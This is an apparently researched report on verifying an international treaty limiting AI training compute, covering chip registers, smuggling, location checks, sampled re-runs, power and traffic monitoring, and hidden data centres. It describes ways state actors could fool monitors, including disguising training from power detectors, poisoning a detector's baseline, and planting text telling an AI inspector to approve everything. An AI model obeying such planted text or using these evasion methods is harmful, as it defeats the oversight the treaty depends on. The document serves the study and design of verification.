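Most of this has precedents. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could monitor the gates of each other's former missile plants for thirteen years, weighing and sometimes x-raying any vehicle big enough to hold a missile. But chips are harder to track because they fit in small vehicles, and their appearance reveals little about what they can do. Checking serial numbers also can't show that a chip stayed in place after the last inspection, and a cheat could replace a working chip with a dead one labelled with the same number.

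The draft also leaves a gap by keeping chips in groups of sixteen or fewer off the register. Members only have to make "reasonable efforts" to notice when somebody combines these chips into a larger group. Scher and colleagues don't expect many such chips to remain once governments have found all the clusters, but that depends on how well the search for existing chips goes.

### Chips already sold

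A register that starts at the factory would cover only future chips, and many chips already exist. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. That estimate dates from 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, and that much hardware needs over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City uses. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* gives growth of 2.6 times for the latest year. If the January stock has grown at that rate since, it is now around 36 million.

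Chips that exist on a treaty's first day would still matter for several years, because they would keep working and a violator needs a certain number of chips, whatever share of the world's stock they make up. If the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, that day's chips would make up 38% of it after one year and 15% after two. Their share would fall more slowly under a treaty that capped production.

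Most of the existing stock of AI chips should be easy to find. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025. Intelligence services probably know where the largest data centres are. But the remaining 29% amounts to more than 4 million H100-equivalents and is spread over many more owners.

Scher and colleagues describe two searches. In the first, each government looks for chips in its own country. It orders everyone with a cluster above the limit to report it, then collects several years of sales records from chip designers and server companies such as Dell and Supermicro. If a buyer hasn't reported a cluster, investigators interview technicians and visit the site. The government can also pay owners to hand over chips, including broken ones that someone might repair, and send undercover officers to trade with smugglers.

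In the second search, other governments check that the first search was honest. They can't easily run undercover operations abroad, and the local police may be helping to hide the chips. Scher and colleagues put most weight on sales records and whistleblowers, with help from satellites for the largest sites. They think even a classified programme probably bought its chips through a traceable channel at some point.

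The plan is to start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. These deadlines closely match the time a cluster at the bottom of each range would need to reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP. If somebody started a forbidden run on 1,000 chips on the treaty's first day, inspectors would be there on day 10, about two days before it crossed the limit. But a cluster of 9,000 chips, which has the same deadline, would cross the limit after about 31 hours and could reach almost eight times the limit by day 10. The two-year deadline for small clusters also conflicts with the draft agreement, which gives members 120 days to find every cluster of more than sixteen chips.

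A government that means to cheat could move chips out of its known data centres during the negotiations. Scher and colleagues want other states to gather information on where the chips are before the treaty takes effect, and to have people at the major data centres on the first day to stop anyone removing chips.

### What a missing 1% would mean

If these searches missed 1% of the January 2026 stock, they would miss 150,000 H100-equivalents, or 9,375 times the sixteen-chip limit. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, 150,000 chips working together would reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in under two hours. In a hundred days they would do 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, 1,300 times that limit. If the stock is now 36 million H100-equivalents, 1% is 360,000.

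A register of 15 million chips would have to be accurate to one chip in 15,000 to be sure that fewer than 1,000 are missing, and to about one in a million to rule out a single hidden cluster of sixteen.

Outside estimates are far less precise than that. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind the world total, relies on company accounts, analysts and press reports, and most of its 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two. It covers five chip designers and doesn't subtract chips that have gone out of service. Inspectors with access to the manufacturers' records would produce much more accurate estimates, but nobody could use public data to check whether a government had declared 99% of its chips or all of them.

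If 1% of the world's AI chips were unaccounted for, most of the gap might be harmless, caused by scrapped chips, clerical errors and small companies that didn't know they had to report. Anyone who wanted to use the missing chips for a forbidden project would have to gather, connect and power them. But the total wouldn't show why chips were missing, so a government with a hidden cluster could blame clerical errors.

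Even a perfect count would do little to prevent surveillance. A small language model with 10 billion adjustable numbers performs about 20 billion operations for each word or piece of a word it processes. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, sixteen H100s could process 800,000 such pieces a second. If an ordinary message contains about a hundred, that is almost 700 million messages a day. A real system would probably be slower, but a secret police force could still scan a great many messages with a cluster too small to require registration. It would have to declare a larger cluster, but the MIRI draft would still allow it to run existing models on those chips.

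### What smuggling shows about tracking

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. These export controls are the nearest thing to a trial of chip tracking, and they haven't worked well. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. That is 0.7% to 7% of a world stock of 15 million, so a missing 1% is quite realistic. The tenfold range also suggests that outsiders know little about the smuggling.

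Trade data suggest that $3 billion of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia alone (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). That amount would buy roughly 96,000 H100s at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the US Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," but maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang had not acknowledged smuggling to China before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Whether Nvidia didn't know where its products were going or preferred not to say, a treaty would need records that don't depend on the seller.

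Huang blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Few companies make AI chips, but the chips then pass to server companies, distributors and cloud providers in many countries. According to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, spoke of middlemen in third countries, and senators also asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore. If Nvidia followed the rules, as Huang maintains, that is more worrying for a treaty than a crime would be, because it would mean that a seller can obey the law and still lose track of its chips after a resale or two.

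A treaty would have some advantages over export controls. China's government has little reason to help the United States enforce American law, but as a treaty member it would have promised to find the same chips itself. Chinese police could search warehouses and question dealers, which American officials can't do. Every later sale would also need approval under the register.

These advantages disappear if the Chinese government itself cheats. Suppose China joins and declares 300,000 smuggled H100s, but actually has 1 million and keeps the other 700,000 for a secret project. The present estimate is too loose for American officials to distinguish this from an honest declaration.

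Legal sales also make smuggled chips harder to identify. Epoch AI notes that a US rule from January 2026 allows exports to China of Nvidia's H200, a more advanced chip than the H100, up to half the number sold in the United States. An inspector who finds an H200 in Shanghai could tell whether it was smuggled only by matching its serial number to a record of sale.

### Renting instead of smuggling

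A Chinese company doesn't need to import chips if it can rent them abroad. An American rule in force since 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round export restrictions, according to the Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls (BIS, 2026).

According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 has 15,824 units, so the threshold is about 758 H100s. Data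 centres that work together as one system count as one. The rule still applies if an operator starts serving Chinese customers after buying the chips. Operators that already serve them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the exporter reports the sale.

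It is too early to know how well the rule works, but it is needed because a register of chip locations does not show who is using the chips. A laboratory in Shenzhen can train a model on a chip in Malaysia that is exactly where its owner declared it. A treaty would therefore need records of both chips and customers, along with checks on what the chips compute. Under the MIRI draft, companies in non-member states could still rent chips in member states, but the technical body would monitor those chips. Scher and colleagues suggest banning such rentals if the monitoring proves insufficient.

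The American threshold of 758 H100s would also be much too high for the MIRI draft. It is 47 times the sixteen-chip limit, and that many chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days. The rule wasn't designed to prevent superintelligence, so negotiators couldn't simply copy it into a treaty. Because an exporter needs a licence only if it knows who the customer is, a Chinese company also has a reason to use a foreign one to hide its identity.

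### Can chips confirm where they are?

Inspectors could visit less often if they could check a chip's location from a distance. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which servers at known places around the world send the chip a message, and the chip replies using a secret digital key stored inside it. The servers measure the time between sending the message and receiving the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the trip there and back takes no more than 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer.

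A check like this could have caught some of the trade through Malaysia. A chip in southern China is around 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so it couldn't reply to a server there in under 25 milliseconds. The method also keeps some information secret, because it reveals only the chip's general location and doesn't require foreign inspectors to enter a military data centre. It would not detect a Chinese customer using a chip that stayed in Malaysia.

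Location checks rely on a key stored in the chip. If engineers extract the key, they can put it in another device near the server, which will answer while the chip is used somewhere else. Scher and colleagues think that current chips would probably not withstand such an attack by a capable state. Existing chips would also need new software, which owners could refuse to install. Bundling it with important security updates might persuade most private owners to accept it, so location checks could soon be useful against ordinary smugglers.

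Chip security that works against states will take longer to develop. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years for security that could resist a state that wants to cheat but fears being caught. They think engineers could then add it to existing chips in one or two years, if inspectors have already found those chips. Until then, a treaty would have to rely on cameras, seals and people counting racks.

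A failed check also only raises an alarm, and a chip disconnected from the internet won't respond. Manufacturers could build in a lock that stops such a chip from working unless several governments regularly approve it. Scher and colleagues mention this as an option for states worried that others will leave the treaty, but don't include it in their draft.

### Chips made in China

The Chinese company Huawei designs AI chips called Ascend. It shipped the equivalent of about 132,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi, around 3% of the five designers' total. According to Epoch AI, China has received about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022, including chips it makes itself, and a big Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the largest American one.

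Huawei's output is small relative to the market, but it matters for a treaty because it could fill thirteen clusters of 10,000 chips every three months. It is also harder for other countries to check. If China declares how many Nvidia chips it has, American officials can compare the figure with records from Nvidia and TSMC, but the production and sales records for Huawei's chips are all in China. Inspectors would have to be inside the Chinese factories from the start, and they would have no independent way to find out how many chips had been made before the inspections began.

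If China stays outside the treaty, it can keep making its own chips even if other countries refuse to sell it any. Those countries could also refuse to sell it the equipment and materials that chipmakers need. Stewart reports research showing that China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the semiconductor supply chain, so this pressure may continue to work for some years.

American export controls could make a future count easier in some ways and harder in others. Limits on selling chips to China reduce the number that inspectors would have to find there, but they also give Huawei more customers and a reason to expand. Limits on selling chipmaking equipment slow that expansion. The MIRI draft would go further by restricting research on better chips and requiring both the United States and China to approve any sale of chipmaking equipment, even between members. Scher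 and colleagues expect the bottlenecks in the supply chain to loosen over time. A count started in 2027 would therefore probably be more complete than one started in 2030, when more of the world's chips may come from factories whose records only the Chinese government can see.

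## Can inspectors tell what the chips are doing?

Suppose a government has declared a data centre with 10,000 chips, and inspectors have counted them. The owner says the chips are used only to answer customers' questions. The inspectors want to know whether any of them are training a model beyond the treaty's limit, but the owner doesn't want them to learn anything else, because the same machines hold valuable models, private messages and perhaps military plans.

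Researchers call this problem chip-use verification. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide it into checking that the declared work is what the owner says it is and checking that the chips do no other work. Neither task covers a small secret data centre, where *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that a violator could continue both research and training.

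Opinions differ on how close the tools are to being ready. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), states can already verify how much compute goes to training and how much to inference, or will soon be able to. Scher and Thiergart found in their 2024 survey that most of the mechanisms they examined still needed years of research, although they thought inspectors with enough physical access could often do without these mechanisms. The 2026 experiments have brought the tools closer to ready, but nearly all involved a handful of chips or a simulation.

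### Logging the work and re-running samples

The owner could keep a log of everything the chips do, and inspectors could re-run randomly chosen parts of it. To prevent the owner from rewriting the log after the inspectors choose, the owner would first give them a hash of it, which is a short string of digits computed from the log. Changing one letter of the log changes the hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to read the log.

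Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from MIRI, combines hashes with re-running as follows:

1. **Capture.** A device called a network tap copies the data passing through the cables that lead in and out of a group of chips, and computes hashes of it. The inspectors receive only the hashes. The owner keeps the data.
2. **Challenge.** Days or months later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random and ask for the data behind them.
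3. **Re-run.** The owner feeds that data into a sealed audit room inside its own data centre. Computers there confirm that the data match the hashes, then repeat the computation to see whether the declared model really produces that output from that input.
4. **Verdict.** Only a short answer leaves the room, such as a pass or the hashes of the suspicious data.

Network taps are an established technology. The German stock exchange records its trading traffic with 60 of them in Frankfurt. But ordinary taps don't have to work against a government that is trying to cheat, and Cankaya knows of no commercial product that does the hashing.

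Re-running everything would take a second data centre, so the method depends on sampling. If a fraction f of the logged work is false, a randomly chosen segment is honest with probability 1 − f, and n segments are all honest with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of catching at least one false segment is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^n

At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 10,000 chips can do a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours, or 0.32% of a year's work. If the owner disguises the run in the log as customer service, inspectors have a 61% chance of catching it by re-running 300 segments from that year, and a 96% chance by re-running 1,000.

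Cankaya points out that for a given f, the sample doesn't have to grow with the data centre. But a treaty limit is a fixed amount of computation, so f shrinks as the data centre grows. With 100,000 chips, the same forbidden run makes up only 0.03% of the year's work, and 1,000 re-runs would catch it 27% of the time. Inspectors would need 10,000 re-runs to get back to 96%. If a segment is one hour's work by one chip, that is still only about 0.001% of what the data centre does in a year.

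The formula holds only if the owner can't predict which segments the inspectors will choose, and if re-running a false segment always exposes it. If re-runs expose only half of the false segments they test, the inspectors need twice as many re-runs. Honest segments also have to pass the test. If one honest segment in a thousand fails by accident, 1,000 re-runs will produce at least one false alarm 63% of the time, and the inspectors will struggle to tell it from cheating. The log also has to be complete, because sampling can't find work that the owner left out.

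### When an honest re-run gives a different answer

Accidental failures are a problem because AI chips don't always give the same result when they repeat a calculation. A computer rounds every intermediate result, so the order in which it adds up a long list of numbers affects the last digits of the total. On an AI chip, that order can depend on how many requests the chip is handling at once. *OVIG* (2026) describes exact replay as difficult to deploy in training systems optimised for speed, and proposes accepting differences up to the size that honest hardware produces.

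Tolerating small differences makes the check practical, but an owner could hide information in differences small enough to pass, for example to smuggle out the results of undeclared work. Cankaya therefore prefers exact replay. The owner would record the type of chip, the software versions, the model's exact numbers, how the chips divided up the work, and how many requests they processed together. Only the last of these changes from moment to moment during inference. Cankaya has demonstrated the approach on a model with 4 billion adjustable numbers, using an emulator that is still slow. The largest models are more than a hundred times that size and run on many chips at once.

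Even with exact replay, inspectors can't tell from a mismatch alone whether it came from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. If they ignore every mismatch, cheats can pass off violations as malfunctions, but if they treat every mismatch as a violation, the treaty will soon collapse. Cankaya wants the parties to measure the normal error rate before the treaty starts and to agree on how to investigate mismatches. He cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating over ambiguous evidence.

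### Keeping the secrets in

Whoever supplies the audit room's computers could tamper with them. The owner could rig them to fake a pass, and the inspectors could use them to smuggle out the model being checked.

Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem when they wanted to confirm that an object was a warhead without learning its design. Engineers built devices called information barriers for this purpose. One of them, CIVET, analysed the radiation from a warhead and showed the inspectors only whether it had passed. But according to Cankaya, three decades of arms-control research have produced no electronics that two rival states both trust, except extremely simple circuits. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope.

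Cankaya proposes using at least three computers, with parts from different supply chains. The owner trusts one, the inspectors trust another, and a third party supplies the third. All of them receive the same data, and an answer leaves the room only if all their answers match. If the inspectors' computer added a stolen secret to its answer, that answer would no longer match the others. The computer could still leak one bit of information by causing a mismatch on purpose, so the parties would set a maximum number of faults. The owner checks the network taps in the same way, by recomputing the hashes and comparing them with what the taps sent out.

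The two sides only need to be able to inspect simple parts, such as the glass splitters that copy light from one fibre into two. This makes the design more plausible than a chip that both sides must trust, but Cankaya presents it as a draft for others to criticise, and questions remain about how to install and power the devices.

A zero-knowledge proof could eventually replace the audit room. It proves mathematically that a computation was done correctly, without revealing the confidential data involved. Producing one currently takes a lot of computing. In one demonstration that Cankaya cites, a chip took 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion adjustable numbers had processed about 2,000 pieces of text, which normally takes less than a second. Sampling would reduce the computing needed, since the owner would have to prove only the segments that inspectors chose.

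Engineers have begun to build parts of such a system. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that Amodo Design, a hardware firm, is making to combine network taps and re-running on one rack of H200 chips. *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a separate test site, set up by the start-up Lucid Computing, with two servers of eight H100s each. The institute that hosts the site tries to defeat the system, and Lucid doesn't see its plan of attack in advance. Lucid has promised to publish the results even if the attacks succeed, which is important because a state would look for the same weaknesses that a developer would prefer not to publicize.

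### Accounting for all the chips' time

A cheat would probably prefer to leave a forbidden run out of the log. Inspectors could detect this by adding up the declared work and comparing the total with what the chips could have done over the same period. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. The owner passes if the unexplained time is too short for a forbidden run.

Inspectors need a very accurate account of how the chips in a large data centre are used. If they can explain all but 1% of the computing time on 10,000 chips, the unexplained time is equivalent to 100 chips working full time, which could perform 10^24 FLOP in 117 days. With 100,000 chips, the unexplained 1% is equivalent to 1,000 chips, which could do this in 12 days.

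An owner could also exaggerate how much chip time the declared work took. If a job needs 60 chips and the owner claims it needed 100, the other 40 are free for something else. To notice this, inspectors would have to know how efficiently the job can run on that cluster, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem.

Electricity meters can show that chips are busy when the log lists them as idle. They may also show whether the chips are training a model or running inference. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and pause about once a second to exchange results, so their power draw rises and falls in the same rhythm. Power draw during inference is more irregular.

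Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this rhythm in simulated readings from a meter on a whole data centre. When the owner didn't try to hide the training, their method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. They also tested eight disguises. The only one that worked was drastically varying the amount of work in each step, which hid the training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods. Over a whole day, the method still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale tests, training an equally good model with this disguise took roughly two to four times as much compute.

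These results are encouraging, but they come from a model of a data centre. The method also gives false positives, because it identifies training by its rhythm and some other work has a similar rhythm.

Sensors on individual chips give more detail, and researchers have tested them on real hardware. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around a chip's power cable and identified training with 97% accuracy. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) reached 98% using readings that chips already output. Both teams used labelled examples to teach a program to recognise training. Detection sometimes fell below 50% when training was disguised in ways the program hadn't seen before.

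*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reversed the approach, using a program that learned only what the declared work looks like and raised an alarm at anything else. On one H200, the program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It also detected all 188 short bursts of training that Kimpson hid within ordinary inference, typically after three seconds.

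It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could probably ignore most of them, because a large training run would set off alarms on many chips for hours, but nobody has tested that at scale.

Kimpson also found a more serious weakness. The program learns from a recording of permitted work on the owner's chips, and the owner can contaminate it by secretly training AI during the recording. When training made up about 5% of one part of the recording, the program missed one form of hidden training entirely. An alarm on the declared work might have warned inspectors, but the program raised none. It still recognised undisguised training, so it would have seemed to work in a simple test. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording as closely as the data centre.

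### Limiting the traffic between chips

Inspectors could make large training runs impractical by strictly limiting traffic between groups of chips, rather than trying to infer what the chips are doing. During training, the groups work on different data and have to share their corrections to the model after every step, so the limit would slow training enormously. It would hardly affect inference, because each group can process requests without exchanging data with the others.

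Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate data transfer rates for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion adjustable numbers. Each group of chips has to send and receive about 10^11 bytes a second in training, but only about 10^6 (one megabyte) in inference. With a limit of one megabyte a second, sharing one full set of corrections to the model's numbers would take 15 days instead of a few seconds.

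A small test version had two servers and four chips. Training produced 2 to 3 gigabytes of traffic a second, while answering text questions produced about 10 kilobytes. Generating images came closest to the limit, at up to 700 kilobytes. The tests also included DiLoCo, a training method that lets each server work alone for long periods before sharing its results. When the servers shared results every 500 steps, total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to around 100 gigabytes, but the bursts were still easy to tell from inference.

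The method is cheap, simple to explain and reveals very little about the owner's business. But the owner could easily falsify this prototype's readings, because the monitoring software ran on the owner's machines. A secure version would need separate hardware. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo has built a prototype that enforces the limit with dedicated network processors.

A traffic limit also doesn't prevent training inside a single group. Scher and Thiergart suggested groups of 128 chips. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, one such group could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 90 days without sending data to other groups. Inspectors could counter this by regularly erasing each group's memory. They would fill it with random data, then ask for some of that data back to confirm that nothing else was left. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes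 for a group's working memory and hours for its storage drives. To continue a forbidden run, an owner would have to move the half-trained model out through the restricted connection before each erasure and back in afterwards. Amodo has done only early experiments with erasure.

A design in Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* adds a router that sends each request to a randomly chosen group. This makes it harder to divide a training run between groups, because the owner can't decide which group does which part.

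Inference is even harder to distinguish from newer forms of training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and a comparatively small amount of training then reinforces the successful attempts. Most of the computation is inference, so most of the traffic looks like inference too. Sarbakysh and Moskvin accept that their limits may not work against it. However, the improved model has to be sent back to the chips that make the attempts, and inspectors could detect this. Loading any model exceeds the limit, so they could require every model to pass through a server they trust, which would check that it is on the permitted list. But some training methods change only a small part of a model, and those changes might be small enough to pass as ordinary traffic. The sampled re-runs could still catch them, because a changed model shouldn't reproduce the declared model's answers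 exactly.

### Security features inside the chips

A chip that kept a reliable record of its own work would make much of this equipment unnecessary. Some of the technology for this exists, and *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes two parts of it. Attestation lets a chip prove that it is genuine and has the latest security updates. Confidential computing lets it run code in a sealed area and lets outsiders confirm which code is running there.

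But according to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), even the H100 has no built-in log that would reveal tampering. Like location checks, such features might not withstand a capable state on today's chips. China would also have to trust records kept by American chips, and the United States would have to trust records kept by Huawei chips. Cankaya advises researchers to give low priority to work on chips that both sides can trust.

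Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about built-in features in the long run, because these could leave the smallest margin of error, but they note that insecure chips might need replacing. A compromise is to put a secure processor next to each existing chip, in a case that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory and control which other chips it communicates with. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years.

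### People, and the six layers

Inspectors who visit in person can check that the taps and meters are in place, that no extra cable leaves the building and that nobody has broken a seal. They can also ask the staff what they are working on, but they can't see what the chips are computing by looking at the servers. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors with this kind of access could make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. That seems right if the run needs many employees to cooperate, but less certain if a few trusted engineers disguise it as routine work.

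Most of the technical methods also require physical access. Cankaya assumes that for the foreseeable future, cameras or guards will have to watch the equipment continuously, because no seal is reliable enough against a capable state. The equipment's owner could insist on teams of inspectors with different backgrounds who monitor each other.

Baker and colleagues combine machines and people in six layers. Each layer has a weakness that another can partly make up for:

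| Layer | Main weakness | What could make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The owner or manufacturer may have tampered with them | Taps and meters outside the chip |
| Network taps | They miss work that never crosses a tapped cable | Meters, which show that the chips were busy |
| Power meters and other sensors, with sampled re-runs | They rely on estimates of how efficient the work was | Taps, which record what went in and out |
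| Whistleblowers | Everyone who knows may be loyal | Devices that don't depend on the staff |
| Interviews | Staff may lie convincingly | Logs, which inspectors can compare with the answers |
| National intelligence | Other states can't easily check the evidence | Inspection records that both sides have accepted |

If each of the six layers missed half of all violations, and the failures were unrelated, only one violation in 64 would get past all of them. In practice the failures would be related. A corrupt guard could let the owner interfere with both the taps and the meters, and a loyal workforce would defeat both interviews and whistleblower schemes.

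Baker and colleagues think that states could, with relatively little preparation, set up the three layers that rely on people, though nobody knows how effective those layers would be. They expect that it will still be possible to get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, which describes a proposal for a US-China agreement, estimates that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare.

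Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for activities that use thousands of chips for several months. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 2,000 chips would perform about 10^25 FLOP in two months, ten times the maximum in the MIRI draft. A treaty with that limit would need more precise tools than the scheme's six layers are designed to provide.

Both governments would also have to accept the tools. On 24 November 2026, a team of Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which distinguishes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification and treats them as complementary. Judging by the names, oversight includes inspectors and interviews, proof includes hashes and zero-knowledge proofs, and infrastructure includes chip features and traffic limits. Shih and colleagues also discuss how the two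 countries could develop the technology in a way that both trust. This could matter as much as the technology itself, since neither government is likely to install a device that its rival designed alone. They find that some mechanisms are more mature than others, and that practical arrangements will need more research and testing.

### What is the inference for?

Most of these methods are meant to show whether chips are training a model or running one. They reveal much less about why someone is running it. A power meter gives almost the same reading whether a model is translating novels or planning a cyberattack. Traffic limits can't even distinguish one model from another, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge.

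A data centre could undermine a ban on superintelligence by using a permitted model to design better training methods, or to write training material for a hidden project, and this work would pass as pure inference.

Re-running samples goes further, because the audit room receives the actual questions and answers. A program there could read them and report whether they break a rule. Cankaya considers forbidden use of a permitted model the hardest violation to detect, and suggests using AI inspectors to find it. One early version reads confidential files and can reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", which limits how much it can leak. Another, Anthropic's Clio, analyses how customers use the company's models and shows staff only general summaries.

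Neither has had to work against a government that was trying to fool it. An owner could plant text that instructs the AI inspector to approve everything, or could write its requests in code. The inspector would also have to make judgements that have no exact answer, whereas checking a model against a permitted list has a yes-or-no answer. A government would also have to let a program approved by its rivals read the work of its army and police, even if the program sent only a few words out of the room.

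Even reading a model's questions and answers may not show inspectors whether it is being used for repression. A police force could ask a permitted model to find one face in footage of a crowd. The computation is the same whether the person is a missing child or the organiser of a protest, so inspectors would need evidence from outside the data centre to enforce a treaty clause against repression.

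## Could a state hide a project?

A government could comply with the treaty at its declared data centres and run a forbidden project at one that inspectors don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight sets of enforcement proposals and found that the proposals focus more on monitoring known chips than on finding unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of enforcement to fail as violations require less computing power.

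### What a secret data centre gives away

A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW), and one with 100,000 draws about 130 MW, according to Scher and Thiergart. Such data centres would stand out in an electricity company's records because they draw this much day and night, while most buildings use less at night. But so would refrigerated warehouses, some factories and cryptocurrency mines (the United States has at least 137 such mines). A cheating government could also falsify the records or generate its own power. The reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred MW, so Scher and Thiergart think a state might be able to power a large site secretly.

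Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat, and satellites can recognise the cooling equipment most easily. Ten thousand H100s fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres but need the kind of cooling towers that usually serve much larger buildings, so a row of these towers beside a small building is suspicious. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

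Satellites can also photograph construction, though a picture of a tunnel entrance may not show whether a state is building a data centre or a bunker. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) conclude in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that a large underwater site is possible, but that the ships needed to build and repair it would probably reveal it. They think a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building would be much easier to use.

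The project also has to buy chips, transformers and chillers from suppliers. A government with a stock of smuggled chips already has the item that is hardest to get. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that about 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

Finally, the project needs people, and their silence can be a clue. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission and concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb. If a country's best AI researchers stopped publishing and moved to the same remote town, foreign intelligence services would probably investigate.

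### How large could a secret site be?

The clues become much weaker as a site gets smaller. The last column below uses the chip speed that Scher and colleagues assume.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | One year's computation, as a multiple of the MIRI draft's 10^24 FLOP limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container | 3 |
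| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 32 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for the size of the building | 315 |
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | About ten times as much of the same | 3,150 |

Koopmanschap and Barten think that sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents are still mostly detectable if nobody is hiding them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. This threshold comes from one analysis, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than a public researcher.

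Clymer's data centres weren't disguised, however. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors can't rule out an actively concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They use sales records to estimate an upper bound. Researchers had traced 15.7 million of about 20 million AI chips to the companies that own them, and could probably trace much of the rest. That would leave around a million chips unaccounted for, so a hidden cluster could hardly be larger than that.

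A site with 100,000 chips would exceed the MIRI draft's limit in under three hours, but it matters more whether the site could reach superintelligence before anyone found it. Astral Codex Ten reports a fairly reassuring estimate from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Plan A, a proposed US-China agreement. The group expects the two countries to trace 98.5% of existing chips. If a cheat hid the other 1.5%, it estimates that the hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

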